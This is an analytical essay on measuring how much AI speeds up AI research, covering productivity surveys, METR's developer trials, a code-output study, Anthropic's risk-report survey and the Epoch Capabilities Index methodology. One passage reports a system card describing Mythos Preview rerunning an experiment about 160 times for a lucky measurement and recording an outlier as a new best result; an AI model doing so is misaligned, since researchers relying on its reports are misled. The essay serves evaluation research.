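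*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ordering. The ordering holds when people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to produce as much value as possible. It may not hold for people who use AI because they enjoy it or who misjudge where it helps.

The wording of Anthropic's poll should exclude projects that people would never have started without AI. But it refers to kinds of projects, so answers could still include Cadillac tasks within a project, meaning extra work that people wouldn't have done without AI. A researcher who would have run an experiment anyway may now produce ten extra charts for it and count them as output.

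METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including researchers, software engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026, and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported being 3 times faster with AI. Three questions about value gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times, which is consistent with people using AI partly for less valuable work. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

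These numbers may still be too high. METR's own staff, who know the research on overestimation best, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

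### Redwood's estimate of 1.5

The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research responded to Anthropic's figure with *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which proposes a stricter definition of uplift. Its measure, serial labour acceleration, is the factor by which a company would have to speed up all its employees, in everything they do, to make up for losing AI. At a factor of four, Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI and staff who could think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast.

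A fourfold increase in speed would be worth much more than a fourfold increase in staff, because extra people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence.

Redwood's best guess was about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering alone, both with low confidence. It thought the figure of four probably measured something else, such as how much longer the median employee would need for their current tasks without AI. It also believed that Anthropic employees who understood the question well would give a figure nearer 1.5 than 4. Redwood expected AI that could automate coding in about four years, and would have shortened this to 1.3 years if the true figure were four. The size of that change is not independent evidence against the higher figure. Redwood's estimate is essentially an informed outsider's judgement, which is partly why it asks for better surveys.

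Speeding up labour speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood's rough rule is that research progress is proportional to labour speed to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If staff worked four times as fast with the same computing power, research would go 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. With a labour speed-up of 1.55, overall progress would be only 1.18 times as fast. These figures are rough, as Redwood considers exponents on labour from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. But it strongly disagrees with Anthropic's estimate that doubling the speed of overall progress would take about ten times the uplift Anthropic's staff reported. Redwood thinks a labour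 speed-up of about five would be enough.

### An estimate from code output

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, arrived at a higher number from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before. If code output rises by a factor *M*, coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and AI doesn't help with anything else, a standard economic model gives an uplift of

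*U* = *M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, researchers get 2.83 times as much done.

The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for less of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa's estimate of the uplift only varies from 2.75 to 2.91, depending on how easily code can replace that work. If the two kinds of work depend heavily on each other, researchers will move time away from coding, so AI must have made coding over 20 times faster to produce eight times the code. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough.

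The quality of the code and the share of time spent coding matter much more. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 because AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. He also adjusts for AI writing longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as much code for a task when they could use AI, though this number is very uncertain. Dividing eight by 1.83 gives a true increase of about 4.4. Kwa sets the coding share at one half, which is roughly what people he asked considered reasonable. If the share was only 30%, the simple formula gives 4.4^0.3, or 1.56, which is almost exactly Redwood's guess. The two estimates could therefore differ mostly because of how Anthropic's researchers spent their time before AI and how much longer AI-written code is, both of which Anthropic could measure.

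### The survey in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has also used surveys to decide whether its models are dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, it concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, so this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

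Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and METR objected in a May 2026 review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a negative one.

More seriously, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought there was a 40% chance would have chosen it, and so would someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand. All the respondents could therefore have chosen it while believing that the risk was considerable. METR also doubts that employees are well calibrated about how AI affects their work, especially when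 judging the limits of a model they have not used for long.

METR considered the small sample and the framing minor problems. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey would help rule out, or confirm, that the model had reached a capability threshold. It labelled the table containing the key question as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Contacting only employees who had given worrying answers could also have made the results more reassuring, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

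METR still agreed that the risk was very low. People outside Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research, and METR had run its own tests of the model. It objected that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing and published no rebuttal in it. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report by describing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its account of the software improvements, and wrote a second version of the review on that assumption.

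Anthropic ran a similar survey for Mythos Preview and reported the answers without following up with respondents. One of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers.

### METR's trials with software developers

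The main reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Fortune reported that METR recruited 16 experienced software developers. They chose tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

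The developers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but their misperception of their speed may be more lasting. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as normal, when their real speed was about 0.84 times normal, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their answer of four would correspond to a true uplift of about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect the same error with such different tools, but only a much larger one would reconcile the poll with Redwood's 1.55.

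METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

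Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, saving 26% of the total time. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of METR's trial, the trial will find a saving of only 10%, however carefully METR randomises the rest.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when METR didn't allow AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while their agents ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the trial found, but the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

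Better trials are possible, but each design has a drawback. METR could pay more for a shorter, more intensive experiment. It could assign a fixed list of tasks, which would prevent developers from withholding tasks but would also leave out the new work that AI makes worthwhile. Or it could randomly choose developers to work without AI altogether, but then even more AI enthusiasts would probably refuse to join.

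### A company that doubled its code changes

Observational studies avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase that colleagues can review before merging it. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

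The company's developers chose for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it, and those who started early had already been submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. He et al. therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This controls for permanent differences between developers and for changes that affected the whole company, but not for a developer starting to use AI heavily just as their workload grows.

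The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Most of this gain appeared gradually as developers used AI more, but some of it may reflect developers using more AI because they were writing more code. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI put the average gain since adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods underestimate a gain that grows over time.

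Developers reached the target without splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days. But He and colleagues could not measure the value of the extra code, and the company checked it less carefully. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Only 21% received a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

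### From software developers to AI researchers

AI researchers write a lot of code, so these studies are relevant to part of their job. That part has probably sped up more at AI companies than it did for the developers in these studies, because staff there have the newest models and use them far more. The software company spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, whereas the median OpenAI researcher used more than that, at API prices, in two days in August. The leading AI companies also probably have a lot of new code, and He and colleagues found a gain of 44% in codebases created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones. However, the age of the code may not explain that difference. The new recruits in METR's second trial came from a wider range of projects, including newer ones, and seemed to gain less than the original developers.

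The rest of the job, such as deciding whether to believe a result, is less like software development. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos Preview running about 160 further experiments after an optimization task, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement, and recording one outlier as a new best result. Automatic tests can often catch a software developer's mistakes, but this kind of mistake could send a research team in the wrong direction for weeks.

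The direction of these findings should therefore carry over to AI research, but their size may not. I would put more weight on Redwood's and Kwa's estimates of 1.55 and 2.5 than on the median answer of four, because they are meant to measure the value of the whole job. Both estimates still depend on guesses about one company's work.

 

An AI company could get better evidence by giving randomly chosen teams access to a new internal model a few weeks before the others and comparing what the teams achieve. Few researchers would refuse to take part, since everyone would keep the AI tools they already use. However, the experiment would measure only the gain over the previous model, and teams share code and ideas, which would make the effect harder to measure.

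## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Outsiders can't run that kind of experiment, but they can test the models that companies release. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Testers then move on to harder ones, so models from 2023 and 2026 mostly have scores on different benchmarks. Measuring progress over several years therefore requires combining results from different benchmarks.

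Averaging benchmark percentages is misleading when models have taken different tests, because a model that scores 73% on an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that scores 50% on a hard one. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, addresses this with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on a fixed list of tests. The index is easy to understand, but the list has to change as tests saturate, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. The index is therefore more useful for ranking current models than for tracking progress over several years.

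The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses whatever benchmark results are available, so it doesn't require a fixed list of benchmarks. It estimates how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is on the same scale.

### The formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which paid for the research. They borrowed the idea from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. Schools use these models to compare students who sat different exams, by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In the index, AI models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

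1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. METR uses the same S-shaped curve for time horizons, but it bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it. Epoch AI infers difficulty from AI models' results, so a benchmark counts as hard if models do badly on it, even if people find it easy.

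A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

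The table shows expected scores on two invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 140 and 160.

| Capability | Score, difficulty 140 | Score, difficulty 160 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 170 | 95% | 73% | 84% |
| 180 | 98% | 88% | 93% |

A model that improves from 150 to 160 gains 15 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 23 on the harder one. The last column shows another problem with averaging percentages, which arises even if every model takes both tests. Capability rises by ten points in each row, but the average score rises by 19, then 15, then 9 percentage points. Someone looking only at the average would think progress was slowing, but the gains shrink because scores are approaching the maximum.

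### Linking models that never took the same test

The method can compare two models with no tests in common, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. Suppose model A has taken only the easier benchmark and scored 73%, and model B has taken only the harder one and also scored 73%. Model C has taken both and scored 88% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one. With a slope of 0.1, C's capability is 20 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and equal to the harder one's, so the harder benchmark is 20 points harder. A and B are each 10 points above the difficulty of the benchmark they took, so B is 20 points more capable than A.

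This works only if C is a typical model. If its developer had trained it on problems like those in the harder benchmark, C might have scored 73% there instead of 50%. The harder benchmark would then seem only ten points harder than the easier one, and B's lead over A would shrink to ten points, even though A and B had not changed. Real slopes are also unknown, so the method needs many connecting models. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

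### Two anchors

The formula depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a starting point and a unit, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

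The 2025 paper sets the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande to 0. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If that version of Sonnet is the anchor for the index, the gap of 0.84 equals 20 index points, so one unit on the paper's scale is about 24 index points. GPT-4, at 1.60 on the paper's scale, would be at about 125 on the index.

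Because the anchors define the scale, a change in the estimated distance between them rescales all the other scores. If new results moved the estimate for GPT-5 10% closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model at 174 would move to about 179, even with no new evidence about that model. The effect is larger for models further from the anchors, and the best models now score well above 150.

### Estimating the uncertainty

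On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it fits the index, to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method starts with almost no assumptions about how capable a model is or how hard a benchmark is. It then draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, in which more plausible values come up more often. A model's published score is its average capability across these sets, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

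The same sets also give the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These probabilities refer to capability as the index defines it, so they don't mean that Astra is almost certainly better than Fable 5.1 at a particular job.

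Results in the middle of a benchmark's range are the most informative. Suppose scores on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 typically miss the curve by ten percentage points when the expected score is 50%. That miss corresponds to about four index points. Epoch AI assumes that scores vary less near the top, so in this example the typical miss at an expected score of 95% is about 4.4 percentage points. But the curve is so flat there that this smaller miss corresponds to about nine index points. If the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes were known exactly, four independent results near 50% would reduce the typical error to about two index points.

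This is roughly why Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. The rule makes the estimates steadier, but it could delay a score for the models people most want to know about. A very strong new model may score above 90% on most tests, and Epoch AI would then have to wait for harder tests.

Scores of exactly 0% or 100% cause a separate problem, because the statistical distribution that the new method uses can't produce them. Epoch AI therefore changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of cut-off can matter because, with a slope of 0.1, an expected score of 99.9% means a capability 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% means only 46 points above. The method weighs each result against all the others, so a model's index score moves by much less than that difference. Still, Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive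 to how 100% scores are clipped* that the cut-off affects the results. The choice probably matters most for the best models, since they get most of the perfect scores.

### Record scores

The table lists some of the models that set records. The GPT-4 figure is the conversion from the 2025 paper. Epoch AI published the scores and intervals for the next four models in September 2026, before it changed its method.

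| Model | Released | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 125 | |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | |

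Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later Bogaart and colleagues reported its score, which is about 49 points above GPT-4's. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where GPT-4 would score 5%, Fable 5.2's expected score is about 88%. The long-run gain is far larger than the uncertainty in any single score. Neighbouring records are harder to separate. For example, the intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap.

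Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well, so the results don't show which curve is right. The choice hardly affects the order of widely separated models, but it could affect whether one ten-point gain is as big as another.

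### What is on the list

The index now uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and uses developer-reported scores for the remaining 14. Epoch AI's *Overview* still lists 41 benchmarks.

Maths and code make up a large part of the list. Eight entries are maths tests, four of them for different versions and levels of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. About a dozen involve software, machine learning or hacking, such as SWE-bench Verified and PostTrainBench. Most of the benchmarks with developer-reported scores are older tests of language and general knowledge, which help place early models on the scale. A few others test office work, games and image understanding. None of the benchmarks tests how well a model chooses research projects, so a rise in the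 index is at most indirect evidence about that part of AI research.

Benchmarks with steep slopes and little noise have more influence on the scores of models whose ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty. For the best models, hard, unsaturated tests therefore get most of the weight. The number of tests in a subject doesn't directly determine the subject's weight, but adding similar tests can still increase it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because the method uses each benchmark's overall score rather than the answers to individual questions.

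Errors in a benchmark's problems also affect the combined scale. Epoch AI adjusts scores for known errors, so that a model that solves every sound problem gets full marks. It did this for the first version of FrontierMath, in which about 40% of problems had errors. The adjustment has a large effect near the top of a benchmark. Judging by OpenAI's audit, the practical maximum on SWE-bench Verified is about 84%, so this adjustment would raise a score of 81% to 96%. With a slope of 0.1, that would put the model's estimated capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty instead of 15. A mistake in the estimated error rate could therefore substantially change the estimates for models near the maximum.

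### Removing and reweighting benchmarks

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by refitting their statistical model 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. With all the benchmarks included, the best AI models gained the equivalent of about 13 index points a year. In 95% of the refits, the gain was between 10 and 15 points, so the general rise evidently doesn't depend on a handful of tests. But this method can't reveal a bias in the list as a whole. If a third of the benchmarks are about maths and code, about a third of those left in each refit usually will be too.

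They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to particular tests. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published results with ten on which none had. The models' estimated capability was 0.12 of the paper's units higher on the first group, which is about three index points, or two to three months of progress. This difference could easily be due to chance. The result is mildly reassuring, but 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The division is also crude, since a developer can publish a result on a test without training for it, or train for one it doesn't report.

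Deliberately choosing the weights can change which model ranks first. In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate index scores for maths and software engineering, which are summarised on its *Alexander Barry* page, a list of work by its head of capabilities tracking. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. An index designed to track AI research automation would probably give software more weight, and might well have put Fable 5.1 ahead.

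### Missing results

When a model has no score on a benchmark, the method ignores that combination. This is fine if the reason the score is missing is unrelated to how well the model would have done, but often it is related. Testers tend to spend money on models they expect to do well, and developers may publish only flattering results.

Suppose a developer runs eight tests and publishes the four on which its model did best compared with its true capability. If each result is typically off by four index points, as in the earlier example, the published four would overstate the model's capability by about three points on average. The credible interval wouldn't reflect this, because the data would contain no sign of the other four results.

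Epoch AI acknowledges the risk of cherry-picking and tries to reduce it by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. This probably works fairly well for recent models, because the benchmarks with developer-reported scores are mostly old ones that the best models would now saturate. Selective reporting would therefore mainly distort the earlier part of the series.

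When even the best models score close to zero on a new benchmark, the results show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method therefore probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The first model to do well on one may initially score too high on the combined scale, and its score may fall once other models also do well and the benchmark's estimated difficulty drops.

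### Taking the best setting

Developers often let users choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across these settings and across the companies that host the model. This makes sense for an index of what models can do at their best, and a company that automates its own research can also choose the most expensive setting.

However, taking the highest of several results selects for luck. If testers try four equally good settings, and each score has a random error of about three percentage points, the highest will be about three points too high on average. Recent models tend to have more settings than GPT-4 did, so this bias may slightly exaggerate the long-run rise. Part of the rise also comes from models using more computing power on each question. Whether to count that as better capability depends on the purpose, since an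 expensive answer may be worth paying for in a research laboratory but not in a customer-service chatbot.

Harnesses are harder to deal with. Ho and colleagues note that results from outside sources generally come from different test set-ups. They avoided systems built around a particular benchmark, such as the many specialised agents for SWE-bench Verified, but ordinary set-ups can also differ a lot. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gap like the one between GPT-5.4's two scores on CORE-Bench (51% and 95%) would correspond to 29 index points. The model's other results would reduce the error, but a model with only four or five of them could still be misplaced on the scale. Epoch AI calls its work an early attempt and lists building testing infrastructure that makes scores properly comparable as one of the remaining tasks.

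### Changes between editions

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change another model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and 169 in November. A change of method explains at most part of this increase, since Bogaart and colleagues report that it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

Older scores have also changed. On the index's scale, the 2025 paper's values for o1-mini, o1 and o3 are about 138.3, 141.2 and 146.7, while the September 2026 table has 136.6, 142.7 and 147.1. No score changed by more than two points, but the gap between o1-mini and o1 doubled from about three points to six. Some of that increase may come from the settings testers used for the two models.

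Small differences are therefore meaningful only within one edition. In the November edition, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and leads Astra by five points. Comparing that 174 with Astra's September score would give a lead of eight.

### What a single scale assumes

The method is designed to give every model a single number, so it would produce a ranking even if abilities in maths, coding and image understanding were unrelated. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture everything a model can do, and that they chose this approach because it was the simplest.

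They do have evidence that the number is useful. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, capability and the fitted curve explained an average of 81% of the variation in models' scores. The number also predicted METR's time horizons, which weren't among the paper's 38 benchmarks. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. In the fit, the horizon doubles with every 4.5 index points, close to the five-point rule of thumb that Naam used.

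Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any two measures of progress will tend to rise together. Suppose developers improved maths and coding at a similar pace but by separate methods, and neither improvement helped the other. A single scale would fit the results well even though no single underlying ability had produced them. METR's time horizons are now on the index's list too, so they no longer provide an independent check on it.

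The scale fits some benchmarks badly, and the errors differ by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and one of them did worse on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies concentrate on different skills. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score on the index despite being very capable in its own field. A system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else might therefore score low.

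The index can also rise because of a narrow gain. A model might have results on ten equally informative benchmarks, three of them in maths. If its successor scores 20 points higher on the maths benchmarks and the same on the other seven, its index score will rise by about six points. A successor that scored six points higher on all ten would get about the same index score. Telling these two cases apart requires the separate benchmark results.

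## Whether one general factor explains benchmark scores

If models that do well at coding nearly always do well at everything else, a higher coding score might be good evidence of a broad gain. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single variable, general intelligence, contributed to all the scores. Researchers now apply the methods that grew out of his work to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

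Studies of benchmark scores usually find one dominant general factor. Finding its cause is much harder, and the cause affects whether a gain on one benchmark should carry over to others.

### What "explains 75% of the variance" means

The table shows invented scores for five models on two benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Average | Coding minus maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 50 | +20 |
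| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 50 | −20 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 75 | +10 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 75 | −10 |

The correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Principal component analysis replaces the original scores with combinations of them, called components. The first component captures as much as possible of the differences between models, and the second captures as much as possible of what remains. In this table, the first component amounts to the average of the two scores and the second to the difference between them.

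Both benchmarks have a mean of 60. Guessing 60 for every score would give squared errors totaling 2,000. Guessing each model's average for both of its scores would reduce the total to 500. The first component therefore removes three quarters of the squared error, which is what it means to explain 75% of the variance.

The three-quarters figure doesn't measure how much of a model's ability is general, or how much of a gain in maths will carry over to coding. In the table, a model that is 10 points better at maths is on average only 5 points better at coding. Models A and C have the same average score, but their coding scores are 20 points apart.

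The percentage also depends on the number of benchmarks. If there are *K* benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component explains

(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

of the variance. With two benchmarks, a correlation of 0.5 is enough to reach 75%, but with ten benchmarks the correlation has to be 0.72. Two completely unrelated benchmarks would still give 50%.

Factor analysis is a related method that assumes each score has two parts. One part comes from factors that several benchmarks share, and the other is specific to the benchmark and includes measurement error. A benchmark's loading is the strength of its relationship to a factor. If maths and coding in the table have equal loadings on one shared factor, their correlation of 0.5 implies that the factor accounts for half of the total variance in each. The factor also accounts for all of the variance they share,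 called the common variance. The same table can therefore produce a figure of 75%, 50% or 100%, depending on the method and on whether the percentage is of total or common variance.

Researchers also need a rule for how many factors to keep, because even random scores correlate a little by chance. A common rule is parallel analysis, in which a computer generates many tables of unrelated scores with the same number of models and benchmarks as the real table. Researchers keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in 95% of the random tables.

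### A dominant factor in every study

An early study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models and 12 tests, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). They concluded that the scores were better described as achievement than as intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in scores from Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a later copy of the same company's results. The largest sample is in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis that examined 19 tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

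| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79.4% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 tasks | 72% of common variance |

The first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's scores on mental tests, so a single dimension appears to explain more of the differences among AI models than among people. But the studies are not independent, since two of them use the same leaderboard. The percentages also come from different methods and numbers of tests, so the gap between 75% and 79.4% means little.

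### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also looked for changes over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but found only 42% of the possible scores. Just 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, short programs and graduate-level science.

For seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component explained 92% of the variance on these five benchmarks. For seven models from the following six months, it explained 77%. Krakauer's explanation is that developers had all been improving models in the same way, by making them larger and using more data, and then began to specialise, for example in code. On a set of four benchmarks, the figure fell to 64% after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but that result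 is based on only four models.

Samples this small can produce large components by chance. When Krakauer shuffled the data for seven models and five benchmarks, the first component explained at least 58% of the variance one time in twenty. The observed 77% is clearly above that, but in every period large enough to test, the second component was no larger than chance could produce. He also found a statistically significant turning point in early 2024 using a series that adds one model at a time, but he warns that neighbouring values in this series share almost all their data.

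The decline might also be a ceiling effect. Average performance on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the maximum, the differences between models shrink, and measurement error makes up more of the differences that remain. The first component could then explain less of the variance even if the underlying abilities were as closely related as before.

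Krakauer sees further evidence of specialisation in the negative correlations that remain after he subtracts the first component from the scores, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders are negative, and the average is −0.24. He takes this to mean that, apart from their general improvement, models trade one ability off against another. In the invented table, subtracting each model's average leaves A with −10 in maths and +10 in coding, and every other model's remainders are also equal and opposite. The remainders therefore have a correlation of −1, although the original scores had a correlation of +0.5. With five benchmarks that contribute about equally to the first component, as Krakauer's do, subtraction gives an average of about −0.25 without any trade-off, which is close to the average he found.

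The pairs that remain positively correlated are more informative. Competition maths correlates with graduate-level science (+0.59), and school maths correlates with short programs (+0.53), which might reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. But this grouping isn't very stable. The correlation between competition maths and science fell from +0.92 in the earlier group of seven models to +0.13 in the later one.

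### Why Zhu's two tests disagree

Zhu asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that a general score misses. He used results from July 2026 on twelve benchmarks, four of which he calls economic. Of these four, GDPval compares models' work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line, and two versions of τ-Bench test whether an agent can use software tools to help a simulated customer. His sample has 96 entries, some of which are the same model at different reasoning settings.

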